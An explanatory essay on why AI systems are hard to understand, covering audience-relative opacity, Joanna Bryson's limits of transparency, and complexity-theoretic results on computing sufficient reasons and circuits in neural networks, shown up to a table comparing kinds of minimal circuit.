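# Why complex AI systems are hard to understand: computational limits, disbelief, conflicting objectives, and responsibility as an alternative to full explanation

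## What makes an AI system opaque, and to whom

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help banks decide who gets a loan, recruiters decide which applications to read, and hospitals decide which patients to see first. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which engineers run a procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples, instead of writing the rules by hand. Large models today are usually neural networks, which can have billions of these numbers, none of them chosen by a person. People often call such systems black boxes because they are hard to understand. The general term for this difficulty is opacity, and its opposite is transparency.

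Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, argue that an AI system's opacity depends on who is trying to understand it and what they want to know. The term "black box" suggests instead that opacity is a property of the machine. They call this the "received view" and find it implicit in most technical work on explainable AI, which treats a short list of decision rules as transparent and a neural network as opaque, whoever is looking. In one of their counterexamples, some researchers who model human vision find neural networks more transparent than rule-based models, because a network also shows how something built roughly like a brain could do the job. In another, a molecular biologist who wants to know how a mutation causes a disease finds a neural network and a simple decision tree equally opaque, since neither helps explain the mechanism.

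Opacity therefore depends on the audience and its purpose as well as on the system. A system is opaque when an audience cannot gain the understanding of it needed for a given purpose, and transparent to the extent that the audience can. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, define transparency in nearly the same way, as a state of affairs in which an audience has access to information that is relevant, understandable and sufficient for its purpose.

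Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a small formula. Everyone starts at 300 points, gains 2 for each thousand euros of yearly income and 1 for each month at the current address, and loses 40 for each missed payment on file. The bank lends to anyone with at least 350. An applicant who earns 35,000 euros, moved eight months ago and has one missed payment on file gets 300 + 70 + 8 − 40 = 338, so the bank refuses the loan and writes to her that she did not meet its criteria.

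The bank's engineers can redo this sum in their heads and see that without the missed payment the applicant would have had 378 points and received the loan. The applicant wants to know whether to contest the decision or wait and apply again, and the letter doesn't help her decide. The refusal is therefore opaque to her, although it is transparent to the engineers, who want to check the calculation.

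Publishing the formula would not help her much. If the missed payment belongs to a previous tenant with the same surname, she needs the entry in her credit file, which is not part of the formula. A regulator who wants to know whether the bank turns away recent immigrants who would have repaid cannot learn that from the formula either, because the answer depends on who applies and who later pays. A system can also be opaque to its engineers but clear enough to an applicant. If the bank replaced the formula with a neural network with a million parameters, the engineers might no longer be able to follow it, but an applicant who learned that one wrongly recorded payment made the difference would have all she needs.

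Hayes and colleagues list four attributes that the required information must have, and each can fail separately. The information may be unavailable because the bank kept no record of her data, or inaccessible because the bank refuses to hand the record over. The bank may also send her a page of coefficients that she cannot read, or a clear leaflet on credit scoring in general that is irrelevant to her case. The last two failures explain why Hayes and colleagues separate transparency from openness, which they treat as an attitude of an organisation. An organisation can disclose a great deal and still leave everyone confused. A leak can also produce some transparency about an organisation that was never open, and they give Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance as an example.

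Philosophers disagree about whether opacity means missing knowledge or an obstacle to knowledge. Paul Humphreys, whom Hayes and colleagues quote, defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all its relevant elements at that time. That definition would make the bank's formula opaque to an engineer who has not opened the file yet. For Claus Beisbart, opacity is the difficulty of gaining that knowledge, and Hayes and colleagues largely agree. His version is more useful here because an obstacle has a cause that somebody might remove.

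### Explanation, responsibility and accountability

People arguing about opaque AI often confuse explanation, responsibility and accountability. An explanation is an account of why a system produced a result. It may cover one case ("the missed payment lowered your score by 40 points") or aim at a full explanation, which describes how the system's internal workings produce its behaviour on all inputs that matter. A full explanation of the bank's formula takes one line, but one of a large neural network is much harder to give. A person or organisation has responsibility when it must answer for a decision or an outcome. The bank is responsible for the refusal, and a credit agency is perhaps responsible for the false entry. Accountability is the arrangement, such as a complaints procedure, a regulator or a court, that lets others identify the responsible party, question it and make it bear consequences.

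Explanation and accountability can exist without each other. A bank could explain every refusal perfectly in a country where no applicant can challenge one. Because it chose to rely on the model, a bank could also have to answer for a refusal that nobody can explain. Hayes and colleagues accept that the two are connected, since knowing what caused a harm helps in assigning blame, but they hold that complete transparency of the algorithm itself is not always necessary or sufficient for accountability.

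Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist and professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, goes further and places responsibility with people and their organisations, never with the machine. In *AI Regulation and the Limits of Transparency* (Bryson, 2021), the abridged text of a talk, she argues that law works mainly by deterrence, and that nobody can guarantee software will dread prison or the loss of money as people do. An AI system with its own legal standing would, in her words, be "the ultimate shell company". She thinks auditors should examine how people behaved when they built, trained, tested, released and monitored a system. She keeps to this position in the abstract of *AI, Corporate Responsibility, and Democratic Legitimacy* (Bryson, 2025), where she points out that human institutions far more complex than AI work adequately although no individual understands them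 in every detail.

### Bryson's three limits

Bryson says transparency should be easy if people design digital systems and can log every step of the design. Her list of limits began as an attempt to explain why transparency so often fails, and in particular why it failed at Google, whose business is information.

Bryson was one of eight members of Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), an outside panel that Google announced on 26 March 2019 and dissolved about a week later after an outcry over its membership. In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, she recalled that the council was due to test an internal policy on facial recognition at its first meeting. She complained that Google's staff could not communicate even among themselves about what they were doing with the panel and why. On 2 December 2020, Google forced out Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its ethical AI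 team, after a long disagreement over a paper on the risks of large language models. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that within two weeks more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against the dismissal. Margaret Mitchell lost her leading role in the same team, according to *Stochastic parrots*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log that takes its title from the disputed paper.

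Bryson's other prompt was her experience at the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, though she doesn't describe any particular dispute there. The Hertie School describes the partnership as an initiative of cooperating governments, initially fifteen, to bring experts together on the responsible use of AI. Bryson was one of Germany's first nine nominees.

In her August 2021 blog post *Transparency is not binary*, Bryson dates her talks on the subject from 13 April of that year. Her curriculum vitae, Bryson (2025), lists a keynote called "Limits of Transparency" in Münster on 9 April, so she seems to have given a version of the talk a few days earlier. Her list of limits stayed much the same through 2021: combinatorics, polarisation, and multiple, conflicting goals.

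**Combinatorics** is the mathematics of counting possible arrangements, and Bryson uses the word for the time, space and energy needed to work through them. Finding the right thing to do requires searching through possible plans, and the number of plans is the number of options raised to the power of the number of steps. Bryson's slides for the July 2021 talk *Artificial Intelligence and Human Cooperation* give the example of 100 possible actions, which yield 100² = 10,000 two-step plans. With ten steps there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, and a machine that checked a billion plans a second would need more than three thousand years. Running many computers in parallel saves time, but it saves no energy and takes more space. Bryson concludes that nobody can know everything, "with or without AI", and that whatever people understand is an approximation. Her slides give the example of a perfect map of Germany,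 which would be the size of Germany.

This is beyond dispute, and Bryson calls it a scientific and mathematical fact, but it does not show that any particular system is hard to explain. A loan model that takes thirty yes-or-no answers can receive 2³⁰ different sets of answers, just over a billion, and still follow a rule that fits on a postcard. A huge number of cases makes a system hard to explain only when no short description covers them. Determining when that happens requires results about how much computation it takes to find explanations, not just a count of the cases.

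**Polarisation** is the division of a population into groups that deal with, and trust, mainly their own members. Bryson argues that in polarised times people use ideas to signal who they are rather than to reason, which may make it harder for them to see what is true. Lower social mobility adds to the problem, because fewer people then know someone they could call to ask how the system works. She had co-written a published model of why polarisation rises with inequality and economic decline, but the link from polarisation to a limit on transparency is her own conjecture, which she calls "pretty speculative."

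People may discount true information because they don't trust its source. This disbelief can hinder transparency even in a society that is not polarised. Bryson wonders how companies such as Facebook or Huawei could be transparent at all when almost nobody would believe them. She thinks Facebook had partly solved the problem among academics by hiring or funding outspoken researchers who show all their work and data. Colleagues who know these researchers have a reasonable amount of faith in them, and also check their results with extra care.

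**Conflicting goals** are goals that cannot all be fully met at once. Bryson starts from the limits of computation. Nobody can take in everything, so everyone works with abstractions, simplified descriptions that keep some distinctions and drop the rest, and people choose what to keep according to what they want. Two people with opposing goals may therefore find each other incomprehensible, "however smart they are". Bryson asks whether this happened at Google. Some staff may have put the company's freedom to act and its lead over competitors above everything else, while the company had hired others to guard its ethical integrity. What looked like a breakdown in communication might then have been a "logical impasse". She offers no evidence about what anyone at Google actually wanted. In her August 2021 post, she calls the goals "mutually exclusive", which is stronger than the "conflicting"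 of her slides, because people with conflicting goals can often each get part of what they want.

Bryson concludes from these limits that transparency requires true information, presented comprehensibly, and a population able to recognise and at least partly understand it. The two requirements depend on each other, since a better-educated public makes the presenter's job easier. She objects to governments and agencies that focus only on the public and ask her how to make people trust AI. She answers that "no one should trust AI" and that the task is to make systems that really are transparent, so that people can tell who is at fault when something goes wrong.

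### What other lists include

Jenna Burrell sorted opacity by its source before Bryson did. Her 2016 analysis, the starting point for much of the later literature, names three forms: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the way algorithms operate at the scale of their application. Facchini and Termine find even this list too close to the concerns of computer scientists. They add, among other things, the case where a model predicts a phenomenon well but a scientist can't learn from it what causes the phenomenon.

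*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) lists eight sources of opacity. Two come from the system's structure, which may be complex or may use representations foreign to human thinking, as when an image classifier responds to patterns that mean nothing to people. Three arise when the people analyzing the system lack skills, tools, or resources such as computing power and money. The other three are social: experts depend on colleagues whose work they cannot judge; knowledge gets lost, as with the old business programming language COBOL, whose last generation of programmers is retiring; and institutions deliberately conceal information.

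| Source of the difficulty | Bryson | Burrell | Mann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, complexity, cost of analysis | Combinatorics | Scale | Complexity; lacking resources |
| Audience lacks the skill | Not on the list, but part of her second requirement | Technical illiteracy | Missing skills and background knowledge |
| Deliberate secrecy | Not on the list | Secrecy | Intentional concealment |
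| Lost or destroyed records | Mentioned, not on the list | No | Lost knowledge |
| Disbelief of true information | Polarisation | No | No |
| Incompatible goals among those involved | Conflicting goals | No | No |

Bryson's additions are in the bottom two rows. Mann and colleagues come closest to disbelief when they advise laypeople to defer to experts and note that this requires trustworthy institutions, but they do not treat lack of trust as a separate source of opacity. In the other lists, the difficulty ends once the right information reaches someone competent to read it, while in Bryson's it may only be starting at that point.

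Her most serious omission is deliberate secrecy. She does mention that burning or deleting the records of how something was built makes it completely opaque, but she does not include concealment among her limits, probably because she was trying to explain why a company that apparently wanted to communicate could not. Secrecy can involve conflicting goals, as when a bank wants to keep its formula secret and an applicant wants to see it, but it needs different remedies. Mann and colleagues recommend legal compulsion, reverse engineering and whistle-blowing against concealment. These can all work without changing what the concealing party wants, but a court order would not help two departments that already talk freely and cannot understand each other.

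### Telling the sources apart

Researchers have long classified opacity by what would remedy it. In *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, Chesterman recommends court orders for proprietary systems and experts for complicated ones. For systems that are opaque by nature, he gives three options: finding new forms of explanation, accepting that some decisions have no explanation, or keeping machines out of such decisions. With Bryson's three limits, we can similarly ask whether the difficulty would be removed by more computation, by a messenger the audience trusts, or by a change in what the people involved want.

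If the bank replaces its formula with a neural network, the model could be opaque in three ways, each needing a different remedy. The engineers may want to know which facts about an applicant settle the outcome whatever else is true of her, but their computers cannot finish the search. More computation would help them. Immigrant applicants may not believe the bank when it truthfully says that the model ignores nationality. A faster computer would not persuade them, but an auditor from an organisation they trust might do so quickly. Finally, the fraud department may want refusal letters kept vague to stop people gaming the model, while the complaints department wants each applicant to know exactly what to change. The letters will satisfy neither department until someone decides which aim takes priority.

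The test can give wrong answers when obstacles overlap. Suppose the network takes too much computation to explain and the applicants also distrust the bank. More computation alone would produce an explanation they don't believe, and a trusted auditor alone would have no explanation to pass on. The answer to each question is then no, even though both obstacles are real. The solution is to ask each question as if the other obstacles were gone. Secrecy can also be mistaken for conflicting goals, because a bank that hides its model would stop if it had different goals. Mann and colleagues sensibly suggest asking first whether anyone is intentionally concealing the system, and then whether the relevant experts can understand it.

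In some cases, the answer to all three questions is still no. An applicant who cannot read a percentage needs teaching or a plainer letter. If the bank deleted an applicant's file the day after it refused her, nobody can recover the reason, even with a computer, an auditor or the bank's cooperation.

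## Why exact explanations can be too costly to compute

Bryson's first limit, combinatorics, comes from how quickly possible plans multiply, but a large number of possibilities doesn't always mean a long search. A librarian who puts 60 books in alphabetical order picks one of about 8 × 10⁸¹ possible arrangements. She finishes in a few minutes because she doesn't have to check the other arrangements. An exact explanation takes too much computation only when no such shortcut exists. Computational complexity theory, a branch of mathematics, studies which problems have shortcuts, and its results for explanations depend heavily on the type of model and the question.

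### Easy problems, hard problems and approximations

Theorists describe the efficiency of a method by how its number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. If a method takes n³ steps, a problem of size 100 takes a million steps, and doubling the size multiplies the work by eight. This is polynomial growth. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps, a problem of size 100 takes about 1.27 × 10³⁰ steps, and each extra item doubles the work. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial method solves. Theorists treat these problems as manageable, but this is a rough convention, since n¹⁰⁰ is polynomial too.

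NP contains the problems for which a polynomial method can check a proposed solution, whether or not anyone can find one quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post on their blog about complexity theory, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) imagine a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. Nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying every group of 300. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

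A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Mathematicians prove this by showing how to rewrite any instance of a known NP-hard problem as an instance of the new one. They often start from satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. A problem that is NP-hard and also lies in NP is NP-complete. Fortnow and Gasarch put the number of NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands, and a fast method for any one of them would yield fast methods for all the others. The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems where a single counterexample proves that the answer is no, such as deciding whether a formula is true under every choice of values.

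The next level up is Σ₂ᵖ, read "sigma two p". Suppose a hospital manager wants to know if she can pick a small team of nurses that will cover every shift no matter which of them fall ill. If a colleague proposes a team, she still has to go through the possible combinations of absences to know that it works. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ involve deciding whether some choice works in every circumstance. Finding such a choice is hard, and so is checking a proposed one. Most theorists believe that the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ are harder than any problem in NP.

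An answer close to the best one is often good enough, and for some hard problems it can be found quickly. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is NP-hard, but if a detour is never shorter than the direct road, a method from 1976 quickly finds a trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. According to *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), an improvement in 2020 lowered that factor by 1/10³⁶.

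Other problems are hard even to approximate well. Suppose a town where no more than three roads meet at any junction wants to place as few cameras as possible at its junctions, with a camera on at least one end of every road. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book*, report that a polynomial-time method guaranteed to use fewer than 145/144 times the minimum number of cameras, or about 0.7% more than the minimum, would prove that P = NP. The town can easily stay within twice the minimum by picking any road with no camera at either end, putting one at each end, and repeating until every road is covered. Whether a problem can be approximated efficiently therefore depends on how close the approximation must be.

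### The smallest reason for one decision

Suppose the bank approves a loan if the applicant has no missed payments (x₁) and has either a high income (x₂) or a guarantor (x₃). With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the model is f = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃). An applicant with all three, the input (1,1,1), gets the loan and asks why.

One kind of exact explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of features that, once fixed, determines the model's output whatever values the other features take. The whole application is always a sufficient reason, but it doesn't help the applicant understand the decision. The smallest sufficient reasons are the informative ones. To find them, the bank can go through every set of features and check whether changing the other features can change the outcome.

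| Features fixed at 1 | A case that changes the outcome | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0,0,0) gives 0 | No |
| x₁ | (1,0,0) gives 0 | No |
| x₂ | (0,1,0) gives 0 | No |
| x₃ | (0,0,1) gives 0 | No |
| x₂, x₃ | (0,1,1) gives 0 | No |
| x₁, x₂ | None: (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) both give 1 | Yes |
| x₁, x₃ | None: (1,0,1) and (1,1,1) both give 1 | Yes |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | None: only (1,1,1) remains | Yes, but larger than necessary |

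The smallest sufficient reasons are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. The bank can truthfully tell her that a clean record and a high income were enough to determine the decision, or that a clean record and a guarantor were. Even a three-feature model can have more than one correct explanation of the same size.

Three features give 2³ = 8 sets, and checking them all fully takes 27 runs of the model. With 100 features there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets, about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer processing a billion sets per second would need 40 trillion years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe.

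That figure is an underestimate because it counts the check of each set as a single step. If a set fixes 10 of the 100 features, the other 90 can take 2⁹⁰ combinations of values, and the same computer would need about 39 billion years to check that one set. Looking only at small sets doesn't help much. A computer can quickly list the roughly 75 million sets of five features, but each leaves 95 features free. The shortest reasons, which would be the most useful to the applicant, therefore take the longest to check this way.

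### Decision trees, points formulas and neural networks

Brute force is unnecessary when a model's structure allows a better method. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* to test the common belief that decision trees and linear formulas are easier to interpret than neural networks. They count one type of model as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering the question for that type falls in a strictly easier complexity class.

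They compared three classes of models with yes-or-no features. A decision diagram is a flowchart that tests one feature at each step and never tests the same feature twice on one path. A decision tree is a special case. A perceptron adds up points for each feature and compares the total with a threshold, much like the bank's original formula. A multi-layer perceptron, the basic form of neural network, has layers of units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative.

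| Question about the model | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multi-layer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips this decision? | In P | In P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | In P | In P | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | In P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs does the model accept? | In P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

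The class #P in the last row contains the counting versions of NP problems, such as counting the choices that make a formula true. Most theorists believe it is harder than Σ₂ᵖ.

Explanations are easy to compute for a perceptron because each feature contributes separately to the score. The loan rule above is a perceptron. It awards 2 points for a clean record and 1 each for a high income and a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least 3. To explain an approval, an engineer ranks the applicant's features by points and adds from the top until the total reaches 3 (here, 2 + 1), which guarantees approval whatever the other features are. If some weights are negative, the engineer ranks features by how much the score could fall if each one changed. With 100 features, the engineer only needs to sort 100 numbers rather than check 2¹⁰⁰ sets of features.

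A neural network's features can't be ranked this way, because the effect of one feature can depend on all the others. Its neurons can also work as logic gates. Suppose a neuron takes two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and outputs a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. It then outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. An engineer can combine gates like this into a modest network that computes any given logical formula.

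If this network answers no on some input, the empty set of features is a sufficient reason for that answer exactly when no input makes the network answer yes, which means that nothing satisfies the formula. A fast general method for checking sufficient reasons in neural networks would therefore solve SAT. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is even harder because it has the same form as the manager's problem with the nurses. It requires determining whether some small set of features guarantees the answer whatever values the remaining features take.

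All of the questions except the last are easier to answer for decision diagrams and perceptrons than for neural networks, which supports the common belief. The last, counting accepted inputs, is as hard for perceptrons as for networks. Even for decision diagrams, finding the smallest reason is NP-complete, although checking a proposed reason takes one pass through the flowchart, following both branches wherever a test concerns a free feature. An explanation can thus be easy to verify even when the smallest one is intractable to find.

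Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right notion of interpretability, and it doesn't account for whether a reader can understand the explanation. An engineer can quickly compute the smallest sufficient reason for a points formula's decision, but if that reason lists 60 features, few applicants will learn much from it.

### Searching for circuits inside a network

Sufficient reasons concern a model's inputs, but many researchers want to know what happens between input and output. They look for circuits, which are parts of a network that they believe produce a particular behaviour. They hope that in a large network, a small group of neurons carries out each task.

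*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) works out how hard this search is for multi-layer perceptrons. It defines each aim of the search precisely as a circuit query, the problem of finding a set of neurons in a given network that has a certain property and stays within a size limit. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that still produces the network's output after the researcher removes all the others. The query is local if the circuit only has to match the network on a known, finite set of inputs, and global if it has to match on every possible input.

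Brute-force search is also too slow here. A network of 1,000 neurons, tiny by current standards, contains about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten neurons, and a computer that tested a billion sets per second would need about eight million years to test them all. The theorems show that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for most circuit queries.

| What the researcher looks for | Local | Global |
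|---|---|---|
| A small set of neurons that reproduces the output alone | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A small set whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that changes the output when held at a constant value | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set whose activity, copied over from another input, brings that input's output with it | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
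| Whether the output survives the loss of any few neurons from a given group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

Only the first row has a proven gap between local and global queries. The other global queries lie no higher than the second level, but Adolfi and colleagues did not determine their exact position. They conjecture that the same gap exists there. Counting the sufficient circuits in a network is also intractable, so researchers have no general way to tell whether such circuits are common enough for a casual search to find one.

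A few queries are easy to compute. One is finding neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another. Another is finding a quasi-minimal circuit, for which the researcher knows at least one indispensable neuron but not whether all the others are needed.

Exact explanations can be hard to compute even for shallow networks. Parameterised complexity studies whether the rapid growth in running time can be confined to one quantity that is small in practice, such as the number of layers. If a search took 2ᵈ × n³ steps for a network of size n with d layers, five layers would multiply the work by only 32, and shallow networks would be manageable whatever their width. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption, no method for finding small sufficient circuits confines the growth in this way, even if the number of inputs and outputs, the largest weight and the size of the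 circuit are also small. They also prove that finding sufficient reasons is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of neurons between input and output.

Barceló and colleagues had earlier found that some questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones. The two results are compatible because a problem can become easier on this finer scale and still be intractable.

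Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help much either. Adolfi and colleagues examined five kinds of approximation and ruled out all of them for finding the smallest sufficient circuit, and also for the removal, constant-value, copying and overlap queries:

- a fast method that always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest set
- a family of methods that come as close to the smallest set as one likes, in percentage terms, in return for more computing time
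- a fast method that is right on all but a small number of inputs
- a fast method that uses chance and is right with high probability
- a method that is always right, and fast with high probability

For sufficient reasons, these results rule out the last three. Even where approximations arbitrarily close to the minimum are ruled out, it may still be possible to find a circuit at most twice the minimum size, just as the town can easily stay within twice the smallest number of cameras.

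### Circuits that pass tests and fail elsewhere

Researchers have repeatedly found circuits that match a network's behaviour on test data but fail on other inputs, a problem they call an interpretability illusion. A network for the loan rule shows how this can happen. Neuron A outputs 1 if the applicant has a clean record and a high income, and neuron B outputs 1 if she has a clean record and a guarantor. The network approves the loan if either neuron outputs 1.

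An analyst tests the network on the four possible applicants with high incomes. When she removes B, A alone still gives the right answers, approving the two applicants with clean records and refusing the other two. She wrongly concludes that A is the circuit for loan approval and that B does nothing. B changes the decision for only one of the eight possible applicants, who has a clean record and a guarantor but not a high income. The full network approves this applicant, but A alone does not.

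With three features, the analyst could find her mistake by testing all eight inputs, but with 100 features, the exception could be anywhere among 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. She can check a local circuit by running it only on the inputs she has, so the local query is in NP. Checking a global circuit means ruling out an exception on every possible input, which raises the query's complexity to Σ₂ᵖ.

Adolfi and colleagues say that this gap partly explains the illusions. Ordinary mistakes also contribute. The analyst in the example tested only people with high incomes, and a more varied sample would probably have exposed the mistake. But better sampling can't remove the problem in general, because the theorem rules out an efficient procedure that can certify for every network that a circuit has no exceptions left.

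They apply similar reasoning to an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues that removes components one at a time, leaving each one out if behaviour barely changes. Because the algorithm runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general. It is better suited to finding quasi-minimal ones, which may contain many superfluous neurons.

### What the theorems assume

All of these are worst-case results. If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method that works for every network, but the search may still be fast for a particular network. SAT is the standard NP-complete problem, yet engineers routinely solve large instances with programs called SAT solvers. Fortnow and Gasarch note that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". Because the local circuit queries in the first four rows of the table are NP-complete, researchers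 can translate them efficiently into SAT and use these solvers. The global query for sufficient circuits has no such efficient translation unless Σ₂ᵖ is no harder than NP.

Training might also give real networks a structure that makes circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence suggests otherwise, because current search methods often give conflicting results and return circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour. This evidence is indirect, since a search can fail because the problem is hard, because the method is poor, or because no small circuit exists.

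The proofs in both papers also concern a particular kind of network, the multi-layer perceptron, and much of the mathematics uses inputs and outputs that are 0 or 1. Large language models use a design called the transformer, which contains multi-layer perceptrons, so the results are relevant to any neuron-by-neuron search through a transformer. They matter less to a researcher who works with larger blocks. If she divides a model into 20 blocks, there are only 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and she can test every one on her sample of inputs. She learns which blocks matter, but not what happens inside them.

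Finally, the theorems depend on unproven assumptions about complexity classes. NP-hardness rules out a fast method only if P ≠ NP. The gap between local and global circuits needs the stronger assumption that Σ₂ᵖ contains harder problems than NP. The result on shallow networks depends on a separate conjecture, roughly that no algorithm can find k people who are all friends with each other, in a network of n people, in time bounded by a fixed power of n multiplied by a function of k. If P = NP, all three assumptions are false, and these results no longer rule out fast methods, at least in theory.

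### P versus NP at the end of 2026

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, although AI systems had settled many other famous problems. In *Open No More*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) judged that none of the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October brought the question closer to an answer. In late November, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that concerns calculations using only addition and multiplication. *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) calls it the most important result of the year in the field. The proof doesn't settle P versus NP, because ordinary computation may be much more powerful than those algebraic calculations.

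Experts disagree about how long the question will stay open. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network of manageable size, and he sees no good approach. According to Basu and Sabin, Scott Aaronson, another leading complexity theorist, wrote in November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Such a proof would confirm what most computer scientists already assume. Even a proof of P = NP might not help anyone explain a model, because the algorithm could be too slow to use.

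Even if P ≠ NP, explaining a model with 100 features might take far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps. For example, a method that takes 2 to the power √n steps is not polynomial, but it finishes in 1,024 steps when n = 100. The exponential time hypothesis is the assumption that rules out such methods for SAT. Under this assumption, every method for 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause of the formula has three variables, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

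OpenAI refuted this hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows slightly more slowly than that. This changes nothing in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The speed-up doesn't carry over to all NP problems either. Fortnow and Gasarch explain in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that translating a problem such as the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT creates so many new variables that the gain disappears. The same could happen with a circuit query. The assumption behind the result on shallow networks may still be true, but the refutation does weaken the case for it, since the exponential time hypothesis would have implied it.

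Two other hardness conjectures were disproved in the same month. The 3SUM problem is to find whether a list of n numbers contains three that add to zero, and a well-known method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points on a map of n points, which took about n³ steps. Many theorists believed no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995, using a result an Anthropic model had found.

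The new exponent for 3SUM cuts the number of steps by about 1.1% for a list of a million numbers, and the reduction for a map of a million points is about 0.7%. Both figures ignore the new methods' overhead, which could easily cancel the gain. Halving the number of steps for 3SUM would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. None of the theorems about explanations depends on either conjecture.

The refutations show that decades of failed attempts are weak evidence that a faster method doesn't exist. Failed attempts are also part of the case for P ≠ NP, but Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, give a reason to find that case stronger. Every problem in NP translates into SAT, so a fast method for SAT would make all of them easy. No theorem like that supported the refuted conjectures. For 3SUM and shortest paths, only 15 to 20 problems each were known to be linked so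 that a faster method for one would give faster methods for the rest.

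## What can still be explained at reasonable cost

The hardness theorems concern methods that find exact or smallest explanations for every possible network, but many people need much less. The applicant refused a loan by the bank's neural network may only want to know whether the missed payment made the difference. An engineer can find out by deleting the entry and running the model again. If the network takes 100 yes-or-no features, testing each change alone takes 100 runs, every pair 4,950 and every group of three 161,700. A computer can therefore quickly find the smallest change that reverses the refusal if it involves no more than three features. Finding the smallest change of any size is NP-complete for neural networks, but a long list of changes would be of little use to an applicant.

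Other ways of lowering the cost weaken the guarantee that comes with the explanation, sometimes so much that the explanation is nearly worthless.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Quasi-minimal circuits are one of the few kinds that Adolfi and colleagues found easy to compute. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares them with three stricter kinds, using a toy network with six nodes. The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and combines the values of its nodes with XOR (⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of the values are 1, and 0 otherwise.

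| Node | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₂ ⊕ x₂ |

XORing a value with itself gives 0. So v₂ and v₃ cancel out, v₄ and v₅ cancel out, v₆ is always 0, and the network outputs x₂. A set of nodes is faithful if it still outputs x₂ on all four inputs after an engineer removes the other nodes. Of the 64 possible sets, 16 are faithful.

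| Kind of circuit | What it requires, besides being faithful | Example | How many exist here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular node breaks it | All six nodes | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller set inside it is faithful | {v₂, v₄} | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful set in the network has fewer nodes | {v₁} | 1 |

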